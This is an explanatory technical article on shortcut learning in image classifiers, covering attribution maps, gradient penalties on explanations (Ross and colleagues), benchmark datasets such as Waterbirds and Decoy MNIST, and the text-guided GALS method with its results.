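# Constraining what a model attends to and how it explains itself, using instructions in natural language

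## Shortcuts, decision rules and explanations

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn their rules from a large set of labelled pictures. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network's answers match the labels. Some training methods also use a written instruction, such as "a photo of a bird", to specify what the answers should depend on. A second model turns this phrase into a map of the relevant part of each picture. Training then penalises the classifier whenever a map explaining its answer highlights something else.

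These instructions are meant to stop a model from relying on a *shortcut*, or spurious feature, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for the rule that exploits such a feature. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) opens with a classifier that has to separate waterbirds from landbirds. In its training pictures, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The classifier does well on similar pictures, but it often labels a waterbird in a forest as a landbird because it uses the background as a shortcut. Shortcuts also occur outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but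 surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

A network's *decision rule* is its learned mapping from inputs to outputs, including its outputs on inputs unlike the training data. No one can write out this mapping in full, so researchers probe it. *Reliance* on a feature is how much the output changes when someone changes the feature, removes it or shows it alone. If replacing the forest with a lake changes the prediction from "landbird" to "waterbird" while the bird stays the same, the network relies on the background. An *attribution map*, also called a saliency or relevance map, gives each part of the input a score meant to measure how much that part mattered to a prediction. People usually view it as a heat map over the picture. It is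 less direct evidence of reliance than changing the input and observing the output.

### Why accuracy does not settle which rule a network has learned

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by location. All three give the right answers on new pictures drawn in the same way, so accuracy on such pictures can't show which rule the network learned. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched the class.

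Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built an even simpler example from five-by-five-pixel colour images. In one class, the four corners share a colour and the three top-middle pixels all differ in colour from one another. In the other class, neither is true. Either rule is enough to classify every image. Their network learned the corner rule at every random restart, although nothing in the labels favours it.

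Other training set-ups are less consistent. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained such predictors for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health-record tasks, varying only choices that don't affect ordinary test accuracy, such as the random seed. The predictors performed differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to expose a particular dependence. Ordinary test accuracy therefore gives a developer little basis for choosing among them. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that such cases need additional task-specific information, and a sentence about what matters in the task is one way to supply it.

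D'Amour and colleagues separate this situation from one in which the data favour the shortcut. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate rule on similar data has to use them. An instruction to ignore the ink would therefore lower measured accuracy, whereas an instruction to go by shape does not lower it in the stars-and-moons task.

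### Input gradients, class activation maps and attention weights

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the use of *input gradients* on deep image classifiers. For each pixel, the method computes how fast the class score would change if the pixel's value changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives all these rates, and their sizes form a map that has the full resolution of the picture and tends to be noisy. The map describes only how the network responds to very small changes to one picture. Ross and colleagues, who built their training penalty on input gradients, concede that the gradients can be too small to be informative when the picture lies far from the boundary between two classes.

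*Class activation maps* use the network's late layers instead of its pixels. A convolutional network, the standard design for images in the 2010s, converts a picture into a stack of coarse grids, each showing where some visual pattern occurs. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) studies networks whose last step averages each grid into one number and adds these numbers up, with a separate set of weights for every class. The paper applies the same weights to the grids themselves, before the averaging, and adds them up into a single grid that shows where the evidence for, say, "waterbird" lies. Software then enlarges this grid to the size of the picture. Its cells add up to the class score, so the map is tied more closely to the output than most visualisations are. The map is coarse, typically 14 by 14 cells or 7 by 7. A variant named Grad-CAM,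 which the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) sets out step by step, obtains the weights by averaging gradients over each grid and keeps only the positive part of the sum.

*Attention weights*, unlike both, are part of the network's own computation. Many language models and many newer image models contain layers that take weighted averages over words or image patches, and the attention weights are the weights in those averages. A large weight does not necessarily mean that the word mattered to the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the weights in text classifiers with gradients and with the change in output after deleting each word. According to the summary in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), the weights often did not correlate with the gradient-based scores, and a completely different set of weights could often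 produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this does not make attention useless as an explanation, and offered four tests for when it can serve as one.

The word "attention" can be misleading here, because papers on image classifiers often use it for any attribution map. The "visual attention" that Petryk and colleagues guide is an input gradient, and their classifier has no attention layer.

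### When a map looks right and is wrong

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating two desirable properties of an explanation. *Plausibility* is how well an attribution map agrees with what people say should matter, and *fidelity*, which they call "faithfulness", is how well it agrees with what actually drives the model's output. A map can have either without the other.

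*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows that an explanation can look convincing without depending on what the network learned. In one example, the network had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the input was a photograph of a junco, a small songbird. Guided Backprop, a modified input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, drew a crisp outline of the bird, suggesting that the network had based its answer on it. Adebayo and colleagues then replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, until no trained weights were left. The outline remained. Guided Backprop was behaving much like an edge detector, which finds contours in any picture without using a classifier. Plain input gradients and Grad-CAM did change when the weights changed.

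Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the network, not that it describes the network correctly. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found attribution maps that indicated a shortcut the model did not use. But a check does have to be able to fail, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses the randomisation test to illustrate this condition. Erasure is a more demanding check, which involves deleting the parts that the map scores highest to see whether the prediction changes, or keeping only those parts to see whether it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg add that fidelity comes in degrees, and that human judgement of a map can measure only its plausibility.

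That last point matters for training with text, because a map derived from the phrase "a photo of a bird" records what a person thinks should matter. Pushing the classifier's map towards it makes that map more plausible by construction. Whether the classifier's decision rule also changes depends on how faithfully the map reflects that rule, both before and after training.

### Three test beds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced *Waterbirds*, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, with ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. Petryk and colleagues added a harder version in which all of them do, so the labels fit classifying the bird and classifying the background equally well.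 In both versions, the test set shows each class equally often on land and on water.

| Group | Training, 95% version | Training, 100% version | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 3,694 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,101 | 642 |

In the 95% version, 240 training pictures contradict a rule based only on background. The 100% version has no such pictures, so information about the intended task has to come from elsewhere. Some of it leaks in through the validation set, the held-out pictures researchers use to choose training settings, because that set is also balanced between backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a developer would ordinarily have only a validation set as skewed as the training data, so Waterbirds scores may overstate the performance of every method tuned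 on the balanced set.

Ross and colleagues created *Decoy MNIST* from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, by adding a grey patch of four by four pixels in a randomly chosen corner of each picture. In the training set, the patch's brightness is 255 minus 25 times the digit, so a 0 comes with a white patch and a 9 with a nearly black one. In the test set, the shade is random. A simple network that reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST got 99.6% on the decoy training set and 55% on the decoy test set. The shortcut is small, separate from the digit and in a known position, which makes this the cleanest of the three test beds and the least like a practical problem.

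*Red Meat*, which Petryk and colleagues assembled from the Food-101 collection, has five categories with 500 training pictures each: baby back ribs, filet mignon, pork chop, prime rib and steak. The training pictures were deliberately left uncleaned, with wrong labels and garish colours, while the test pictures were cleaned more thoroughly. Some side items are also more common in certain classes; sauce, for example, accompanies ribs more often than steak. Because no one has planted a shortcut or listed the ones that exist, a gain on *Red Meat* is closer to what a practitioner would want, but harder to attribute to any particular change in the decision rule.

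### Scoring a classifier and scoring its map

Ordinary accuracy can be high even when a model fails on rare combinations, so researchers divide the test set into groups. On Waterbirds, each group is a combination of class and background, as in the table. *Per-group accuracy* is the unweighted mean of the groups' accuracies, and *worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of them. A classifier that used only the background would be right on about 95% of pictures resembling the 95% training set, but its per-group accuracy would be 50% and its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

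Real networks perform somewhere in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network on the 95% version until it classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. This average weights each group by its share of the training data, so it is not comparable with the equal-weight averages in later papers. For the 100% version, Petryk and colleagues report that a standard network had a per-group accuracy of 69.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 34.3%. The worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.3 points over ten training runs, so a small improvement in a single run could easily be due to chance.

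The other two test beds, Decoy MNIST and Red Meat, do not cross class with shortcut in this way. *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification* (Yang, 2026) uses the ten digits and the five kinds of meat as groups. A standard network scores 0% on its worst digit and 48.0% on its worst kind of meat. The 0% is hard to explain without the grey patches, but the 48.0% might be due as much to two kinds of meat looking alike as to any shortcut.

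The *Pointing Game* scores the map, regardless of whether the classifier's answer is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) devised it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* to compare methods of making maps. A map scores a hit if its highest point falls on the object or within 15 pixels of it, and a method's score is its share of hits. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so a hit rate should be compared with a baseline of always pointing at the middle of the picture, which scored 69.5% on one standard collection and 27.7% on a more cluttered one.

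The Pointing Game measures plausibility, because a human annotator outlines the object. Its hit rate does not always track accuracy. On the 100% version of Waterbirds, Petryk and colleagues compared a standard network with one trained to give the rarer class more weight. Worst-group accuracy was nearly the same (34.3% and 34.8%), but the hit rate fell from 46.5% to 26.3%. They could not run the test on Red Meat because they had no outlines of the meat.

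### One sentence in place of many masks

The practical reason for using language is that it can guide a model when pictures have no outlines marking the relevant regions. Earlier methods for constraining a classifier's explanations, including the one by Ross and colleagues, relied on masks, so someone had to mark which pixels should not matter in each annotated picture. Such annotation is expensive, and Yang worries that it may also reflect the annotator's subjective view. Petryk and colleagues wrote just two short prompts for the 4,795 training pictures of Waterbirds, "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird", and a pretrained model that links pictures with text used them to produce a map for every picture.

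Writing a prompt of this kind takes less knowledge than making a mask or a list of shortcuts. The writer needs to know that the task concerns birds, but doesn't need to know that the backgrounds are skewed or what distinguishes a waterbird from a landbird. The prompt is also easy to change. Petryk and colleagues kept the pictures and labels of the 100% version, replaced the bird prompts with phrases such as "a photo of a landscape", and obtained a better background classifier than standard training produced. Where a task needs finer direction, the text can vary by class, which requires only one description per class, however many pictures the class contains.

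## Penalising input gradients: the original method and its argument

Petryk and colleagues use a penalty on input gradients that Ross and colleagues designed in 2017 for hand-made masks. Ross and colleagues justified the penalty with a conditional argument, and text-guided methods rely on the same argument.

The penalty combines two older ideas. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) wanted small changes in a network's input to have little effect on its output. They added a term to the usual training error that grows with the size of the derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs. This term treats all inputs alike, regardless of which ones should matter.

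In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), one of the annotators highlighted the phrases in 1,800 film reviews that justified calling each review positive or negative. The researchers then made copies of each review with one highlighted phrase deleted, and required a linear classifier to be less confident about each copy than about the original. At the largest training size, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting and labelling together took most annotators about twice as long as labelling alone. The constraint applies directly to the classifier's output for the altered text and doesn't use an attribution map.

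### The loss, term by term

Ross and colleagues train a network to minimise the sum of three terms:

$$
L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^{2}}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \underbrace{\beta\sum_i \theta_i^{2}}_{\text{weight decay}}
$$

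Here *n* runs over the training examples, *d* over the input values of one example (such as its pixels) and *k* over the classes. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to class *k*, and the $\theta_i$ are the network's weights. The entry $A_{nd}$ of the mask $A$ is 1 if someone has marked input value *d* of example *n* as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise.

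The "right answers" term is the cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. For each example, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so it is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9 and 0.693 when it is 0.5. The weight decay term discourages large weights, which makes the network's output vary more smoothly with its input.

For one example, the "right reasons" term starts from the sum of the logarithms of all the class probabilities. It takes the derivative of this sum with respect to each input value that the mask marks, squares these derivatives, adds them up and multiplies the total by λ. In the slides of their 2017 talk, Ross and colleagues interpret the sum of logarithms, up to sign and scale, as "distance from total uncertainty". The sum is highest when all classes are equally likely and falls as one class becomes much more probable than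 the rest. The penalty therefore grows when a marked input value pushes the network towards or away from a decision, whichever class it favours. Using only the predicted class's log probability worked about as well but was slightly less stable.

The term shrinks gradients inside the mask but does not enlarge them outside it. Ross and colleagues give two reasons. First, when an example is far from the boundary between classes, even the relevant gradients should be small, because slightly changing a few of the bird's pixels should not change which bird the network predicts. Second, no one knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, so there is no target to train towards. The penalty therefore discourages the network from using some evidence without encouraging it to use any other. A network that ignored its input altogether would incur no penalty from this term, and only the cross-entropy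 term discourages that outcome.

Ross and colleagues preferred a soft penalty to deleting the marked pixels because even human masks can be imprecise, and the network can't use a deleted pixel even if the mask marked it by mistake. The masks can differ from one example to the next, and an example without a mask adds nothing to the penalty. When every entry of $A$ is 1, the penalty comes close to Drucker and Le Cun's, which can improve accuracy on new data by itself.

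Validation accuracy is a poor guide to choosing λ when the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size, which meant a λ of about 1,000 in most of their experiments. Changing λ by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger λ outweighed the cross-entropy and left the network's predictions no better than chance.

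Training with this term takes a lot of computing resources, because updating the weights requires the derivative of a derivative. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) report in *Interpretations are Useful* that even the simplest gradient-based penalties more than double the memory needed.

### The penalty in a model with two features

A logistic classifier is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it has two inputs, the bird's shape $x_1$ and a background shortcut $x_2$. It computes a score $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and turns it into the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ of "waterbird". The probability of "landbird" is $1-p$. As $z$ rises, $\log p$ changes at the rate $1-p$ and $\log(1-p)$ at the rate $-p$, and $z$ itself changes by $w_2$ for each unit of $x_2$. If the mask marks the shortcut, the quantity inside the square is therefore

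$$
\frac{\partial}{\partial x_2}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = w_2(1-2p).
$$

For a picture whose correct label is "waterbird", a weight of 2 on the shortcut and a predicted probability of 0.9 give a marked gradient of 2(1 − 1.8) = −1.6, and its square is 2.56. The table compares this with other weights and probabilities.

| Shortcut weight | Probability of "waterbird" | Marked gradient | Squared | Cross-entropy |
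|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | −1.6 | 2.56 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.64 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.511 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

Halving the shortcut weight cuts the penalty to a quarter. But the penalty falls faster if the weight stays at 2 and the model only becomes less confident, and it reaches zero at a probability of 0.5. Yet the shortcut has the most influence on the probability at that point. The probability changes at the rate $w_2\,p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 per unit of $x_2$ when the probability is 0.5 and 0.18 when it is 0.9.

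Cross-entropy usually discourages the model from avoiding the penalty by retreating to a probability of 0.5. In the top row, a λ of about 0.04 makes the penalty and the cross-entropy equal, as Ross and colleagues recommend. Retreating to 0.5 would then reduce the penalty by about 0.1 but increase the cross-entropy by 0.59. If the bird's shape also predicts the label, the model can do better by reducing $w_2$ to zero and raising $w_1$ to compensate, which removes the penalty and keeps the confidence. If shape predicts the label poorly, the model has to give up accuracy or keep some of the shortcut.

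In this model, removing the gradient removes the feature. If the marked gradient is zero on all the training pictures and the probability differs from 0.5 on at least one of them, then $w_2$ must be zero. The score becomes $w_1x_1 + b$, and no change to the background, however large, can affect the answer, even on pictures unlike any in the training set. The proof depends on the same $w_2$ determining the response to the background on every picture. A network with hidden layers has no such weight, so its output can be flat around every training picture and still change when someone swaps the whole background.

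### The 2017 experiments and later reruns

Ross and colleagues ran their experiments on a network with two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units. On the toy colour images, ordinary training always produced the corner rule. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, the largest gradients moved to the top-middle pixels. This switch required about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset. Fifty were enough if every minibatch, the small set of examples behind each weight update, included annotated ones. Over a wide range of intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of the two rules.

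The evidence for this switch is the location of the gradients, which is what the penalty acts on. Accuracy can't confirm the switch, because every image satisfies both rules or neither. The amount of data the network needed gives some indirect support. With everything except the corners masked, it reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Masking the corners instead lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough, perhaps because the top-middle rule is harder to learn.

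*Decoy MNIST* provides a better test because the grey patches are random in the test set. Marking the patches as irrelevant raised accuracy from 55% to about the 96% that the same design reaches on ordinary MNIST. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, reran the penalty and found a smaller but still large gain in average accuracy over the groups, from 63.9% to 92.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to 85.4%. The result depends on how the decoy is built. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) uses a version of *Decoy-MNIST* in which the decoy fills half the picture and swaps sides at random with the digit. On that version, the gradient penalty worked far less well alone than when combined with training for robustness to changes in the irrelevant half.

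Iris-Cancer, the remaining dataset with a planted shortcut, provides a direct test of reliance on the shortcut. Ross and colleagues took 100 tumour records, half from each of two diagnostic classes, and added the four measurements of an iris flower to each. Each class was always paired with its own iris species, so the flower measurements revealed the class. An ordinary network averaged 92% accuracy on test records with the flower measurements and 81% without them. With the four flower features marked as irrelevant, accuracy was almost the same either way. Here the penalty did change how the network responded when features were removed, but the dataset is tiny and the shortcut is in the same four columns of every record.

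The penalty has worked less well on skin-lesion photographs. In a widely used collection, about half the benign lesions appear with a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do. Rieger and colleagues marked the patches and compared the 2017 penalty with ordinary training on test images without patches. The AUC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, was 0.87 with ordinary training and 0.75 with the penalty. Memory limits prevented them from trying many settings, so poor tuning may account for part of the difference. On photographs from the same source, Ghitu and colleagues found that the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. They argue that the penalised network had become insensitive to the lesion as well as to the patch. They also argue that the penalty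 needs heavy weight decay to work well, and that weight decay smooths the network's response to relevant and irrelevant features alike.

### Finding another explanation without a mask

A mask presupposes that someone knows what the network should ignore. For cases where no one does, Ross and colleagues devised a procedure called "find-another-explanation", which makes its own masks:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
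2. Compute its input gradients on the whole training set and mark the largest ones. The usual cut-off was 67% of the largest value, which marked between 2% and 5% of the entries.
3. Train a new network with these entries as the mask, so that it has to find other evidence.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the mask and repeat, until accuracy drops or the gradients stop moving.

This produces a set of networks that are accurate for different reasons, and an expert picks the one with the best reasons. On the toy colour images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top-middle pixels. The third could use neither and did no better than guessing, although Ross and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading because they had to raise λ to a million to get it. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition recovered ordinary MNIST accuracy, but by the last repetition some networks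 had gone back to using the grey patches. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the words with the largest gradients changed from one network to the next, and test accuracy was unstable.

The 2017 paper presents the stopping point as a sign that the procedure has covered all the possible models. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, says only that it "may have" and gives a counterexample. Points lie on a plane, with one class at the upper right and the other at the lower left. Either coordinate alone is enough to separate the classes, but a network tends to draw a diagonal boundary that uses both. Both gradients are then large everywhere, so the mask covers both coordinates after one round and the procedure never finds the two simpler rules. Ross's remedy is to train the networks together and penalise them when their gradients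 point along the same line. On this example, it produced one horizontal and one vertical boundary.

Someone still has to choose among the networks after training. Someone who writes an instruction makes that choice before training, and a mistake in the instruction is harder to notice because there is no other network to compare with.

### From a conditional claim to four premises

Ross and colleagues argue that if "explanations faithfully describe a model's underlying behavior", then making the explanations fit what people know about a task should make the behaviour fit that knowledge better too. Rieger and colleagues state the same assumption when they set out the general form of such losses. After reporting the experiments, Ross's thesis makes the stronger claim that the penalty "actually changes why our model makes predictions".

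When the constraint begins as text, the argument needs more than faithful explanations. Between the sentence and the classifier there is also a *guidance map*, the map or mask that another model produces from the text. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The text names the right features.
2. The guidance map locates them.
3. The attribution map tracks reliance.
4. Training lowers the penalty by lowering reliance.

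The 2017 experiments with hand-specified masks provide evidence only about premises 3 and 4. Ross and colleagues had planted the shortcuts themselves, so they already knew which features were irrelevant and where they were.

Measuring the classifier alone cannot show whether the text names the right features, because that depends on the task. The text fails to name the right features if an expert who sees only those features cannot assign the label, or if they include a shortcut. For example, "a photo of a bird" would be the wrong instruction for a task in which habitat legitimately matters. As Rieger and colleagues point out, training a model towards a wrong or biased explanation makes the model wrong or biased.

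The guidance map is easier to check. A developer can outline the bird by hand in a sample of pictures and compare each outline with the map. If the map often misses the bird or includes the water around it, the premise fails even if the words were well chosen. Training may then penalise the classifier for using the bird, or fail to penalise it for using the water.

The claim that the attribution map shows what a network relies on is false if some networks have a nearly blank map over the background but change their answers when the background changes. A bright region that the network does not use is also evidence against the claim. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) studied pictures with two blocks, one containing a digit and the other an uninformative pattern. For a simplified version of this task, they proved that the input gradients of ordinary networks with one hidden layer do not single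 out the informative part of each picture.

The fourth premise is that the map still reflects reliance after training with the penalty. A map may describe ordinary networks well but stop doing so once training rewards them for producing maps that look a certain way. The logistic model contains a mild case, since lower confidence reduces its penalty while the shortcut keeps its full weight. Testing the premise requires measuring reliance before and after penalised training. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, provide a suitable measure. They pasted items of clothing onto photographs, planted shortcuts, and tested each trained network on inputs that showed only the clothing and on inputs that showed only the shortcut. The accuracy on clothing minus the accuracy on shortcuts indicates which evidence the network relies on more. If the penalty falls but this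 score does not change, premise 3 or premise 4 is false. Comparing the map with reliance in the unpenalised network can help to tell which. If the two agreed before penalised training and disagree after it, the training broke the link between them.

A rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than a change in this preference, because smaller gradients everywhere or stronger weight decay can raise accuracy regardless of what the mask covers. A fair comparison therefore includes a network trained with the same weight decay and a mask that covers the whole image.

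## What a sentence can specify, and the first system built on it

Training with text can correct a classifier only if the text names the right features. How much the writer has to know depends on the kind of text. The writer can name the object of the task ("a photo of a bird"), a broader category that covers every class, the distractors around the object, the typical features of each class, or the parts of the object that matter.

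### What the writer has to know

Anyone who understands the task can name the object, but the name doesn't specify which of the object's features the classifier should use. If most waterbirds in the training set were white, a classifier that relied on colour would still satisfy "a photo of a bird". Naming only the object can also exclude useful context. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) point out in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* that water can support the answer "duck" and a branch the answer "lorikeet". A classifier meant for wild ducks could reasonably use the water, but training with "a photo of a duck" would penalise it for doing so.

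Specifying a broader category doesn't require knowing the bias either. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this category the superclass. It is "bird" for waterbirds and landbirds, "dog" for four breeds, and "a cat or a dog" for a task that includes both. To justify using it, they imagine a dataset where every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. Standard training on it would produce essentially the same network whether the labels stood for birds or for backgrounds. The pictures and labels alone can't determine which features are spurious, because that depends on what the labels mean. The superclass supplies part of this meaning, but it excludes only features outside the bird.

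Naming the distractors usually requires knowing the bias. For Decoy MNIST, *Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) combined the object word "digit" with background words such as "corner", "patch" and "box", which describe the planted grey square. The resulting network reached 96.2% test accuracy, compared with 52.8% for standard training and 99.0% for the 2017 gradient penalty with hand-made masks. Yang's later method, R4RR (Right for the Right Regions), combines the class names with a list of common context categories.

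A language model can draft a list of distractors for someone who doesn't know what the bias is. *SpurLens* (2025), which looks for shortcuts in models that take both pictures and text, uses GPT-4 to list background elements that commonly appear with a class. It then uses further questions to GPT-4 to remove anything that is part of the object or cannot exist without it. Water would pass both tests for ducks, whether it is a shortcut or useful context. The classifier can also still use any distractor missing from the list.

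Describing each class requires knowing how the classes differ. Experts may know this, and *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) starts from a human specification of each class's important features. Elisha and colleagues instead use a language model to propose concepts for each class, including parts such as "long beak" and "wings". They then run an open-vocabulary segmenter, a model that outlines whatever a phrase names, on 30 pictures per class and keep only the concepts it finds in more than 15% of them. Even a good list of parts does not determine whether the classifier should use the beak's shape or its colour.

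This frequency check would not remove "water" from a list for the waterbirds in Waterbirds, because nearly all their training pictures contain water. A second check compares the area covered by all the concepts with the object's outline. It favours parts of the object over context, so it would count against water even for the wild ducks. Someone has to decide whether water belongs on the list, based on where the classifier will be used.

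### How GALS turns a prompt into a penalty

Petryk and colleagues knew of no earlier work that used a language specification to improve visual attention on biased data. They named their 2022 system GALS, for Guiding visual Attention with Language Specification. It divides the work between two models. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web, recognises common things such as birds but is poor at telling waterbirds from landbirds. A convolutional network can learn that finer distinction from labelled pictures, but it also learns the backgrounds. GALS therefore uses CLIP only to find the bird:

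1. Someone writes a few short prompts for the task.
2. For every training picture, CLIP and Grad-CAM produce one map per prompt, showing which regions make the picture match the text.
3. The software combines the maps, enlarges the result from 7 by 7 cells to the size of the picture and scales it to values between 0 and 1.
4. A separate classifier trains on the pictures and labels, with a penalty on input gradients wherever the map is low.

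After training, the classifier works without CLIP and without the text. Its loss is

$$
L = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\log\hat y_i \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\frac{dy}{dX_i}\,(1-A_i)\right|
$$

where *m* is the number of pictures in a batch, $X_i$ is a picture and $A_i$ is its guidance map. The first term is the cross-entropy. In the second, one minus the map takes the place of the hand-made mask. If the map is 0.9 on the bird and 0.2 on the lake, the weights are 0.1 and 0.8, so a gradient of a given size costs eight times as much on the lake. Unlike the 2017 masks, the weights are graded, because the map is only an estimate of which pixels matter. GALS also uses absolute values instead of squares.

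As in the 2017 method, nothing rewards a large gradient on the bird, so the classifier has to learn from the labels which of the bird's features to use.

### Results on birds, meat and people

Petryk and colleagues compared GALS with a standard network, a network that gives the rarer class more weight, and an attention branch network, which learns its own map of important regions without text. They also classified images with CLIP, both directly and by training a linear classifier on its features. The table gives accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent.

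| Method | 95% version, per-group | 95% version, worst group | 100% version, per-group | 100% version, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 86.9 | 73.1 | 69.8 | 34.3 |
| Class weighting | 86.7 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 34.8 |
| Attention branch network | 86.0 | 65.0 | 72.2 | 41.6 |
| CLIP, used directly | 73.2 | 43.5 | 75.7 | 46.7 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP features | 80.6 | 56.9 | 68.4 | 32.2 |
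| GALS | 89.1 | 76.5 | 79.7 | 56.7 |

On the 95% version, GALS beat the next best method, class weighting, by 2.88 points in the worst group. This gain is modest given the standard deviations of 2.4 and 2.0 points over ten runs. On the 100% version, GALS beat the attention branch network by 15.15 points. Petryk and colleagues highlight this margin, but CLIP used directly also beat the attention branch network, and GALS beat CLIP by only 10 points. The larger gain on the 100% version makes sense because none of its training pictures contradict the background rule. These scores also depend on tuning, which Yang repeated for GALS in 2026.

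CLIP's weakness at this task was a reason to train a separate classifier. Newer vision-language models can follow the instruction directly. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that prompting such models to judge the object and not the background raised accuracy on Waterbirds for every model tested, without further training. However, this approach requires running a large model on every new picture, whereas GALS produces an ordinary image classifier.

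The classifier's maps improved along with its accuracy. On the 100% version, the Pointing Game hit rate rose from 46.5% for the standard network to 59.3% for GALS. Petryk and colleagues made these maps with RISE, which covers random parts of a picture and records how the output changes. The penalty reduces input gradients, so the improvement appears in a different kind of map from the one the penalty acts on. With GALS, the map's highest point still missed the bird in about four out of ten pictures.

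For Red Meat, the prompts were "an image of meat" and "a photo of meat". GALS reached 71.20% accuracy, compared with 67.39% for the standard network and 69.44% for the attention branch network, with standard deviations of about one point. The prompts may not exclude every suspected shortcut. For example, sauce often lies on top of the ribs, so a map for "meat" may well include it.

The last task was to predict a person's apparent gender in photographs from the MSCOCO collection. The labels came from words in the captions, not from the people photographed. The training set had more than twice as many pictures of men as of women, and the prompts named only "a person". For every 100 men and 100 women in the test set, the standard network predicted "man" 112 times and "woman" 73 times. With GALS, the figures were 102 and 86.

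This better balance came mostly from shifting errors from women to men. The share of women labelled correctly rose from 66.8% to 74.2%, while the share of men fell from 83.6% to 79.8%. For every 100 men and 100 women, the standard network misclassified 34.8 people as the other gender, and GALS misclassified 34.4. The result is fairer by the measures Petryk and colleagues chose, but it is weak evidence that the classifier stopped relying on people's surroundings.

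### The same training pictures with a different sentence

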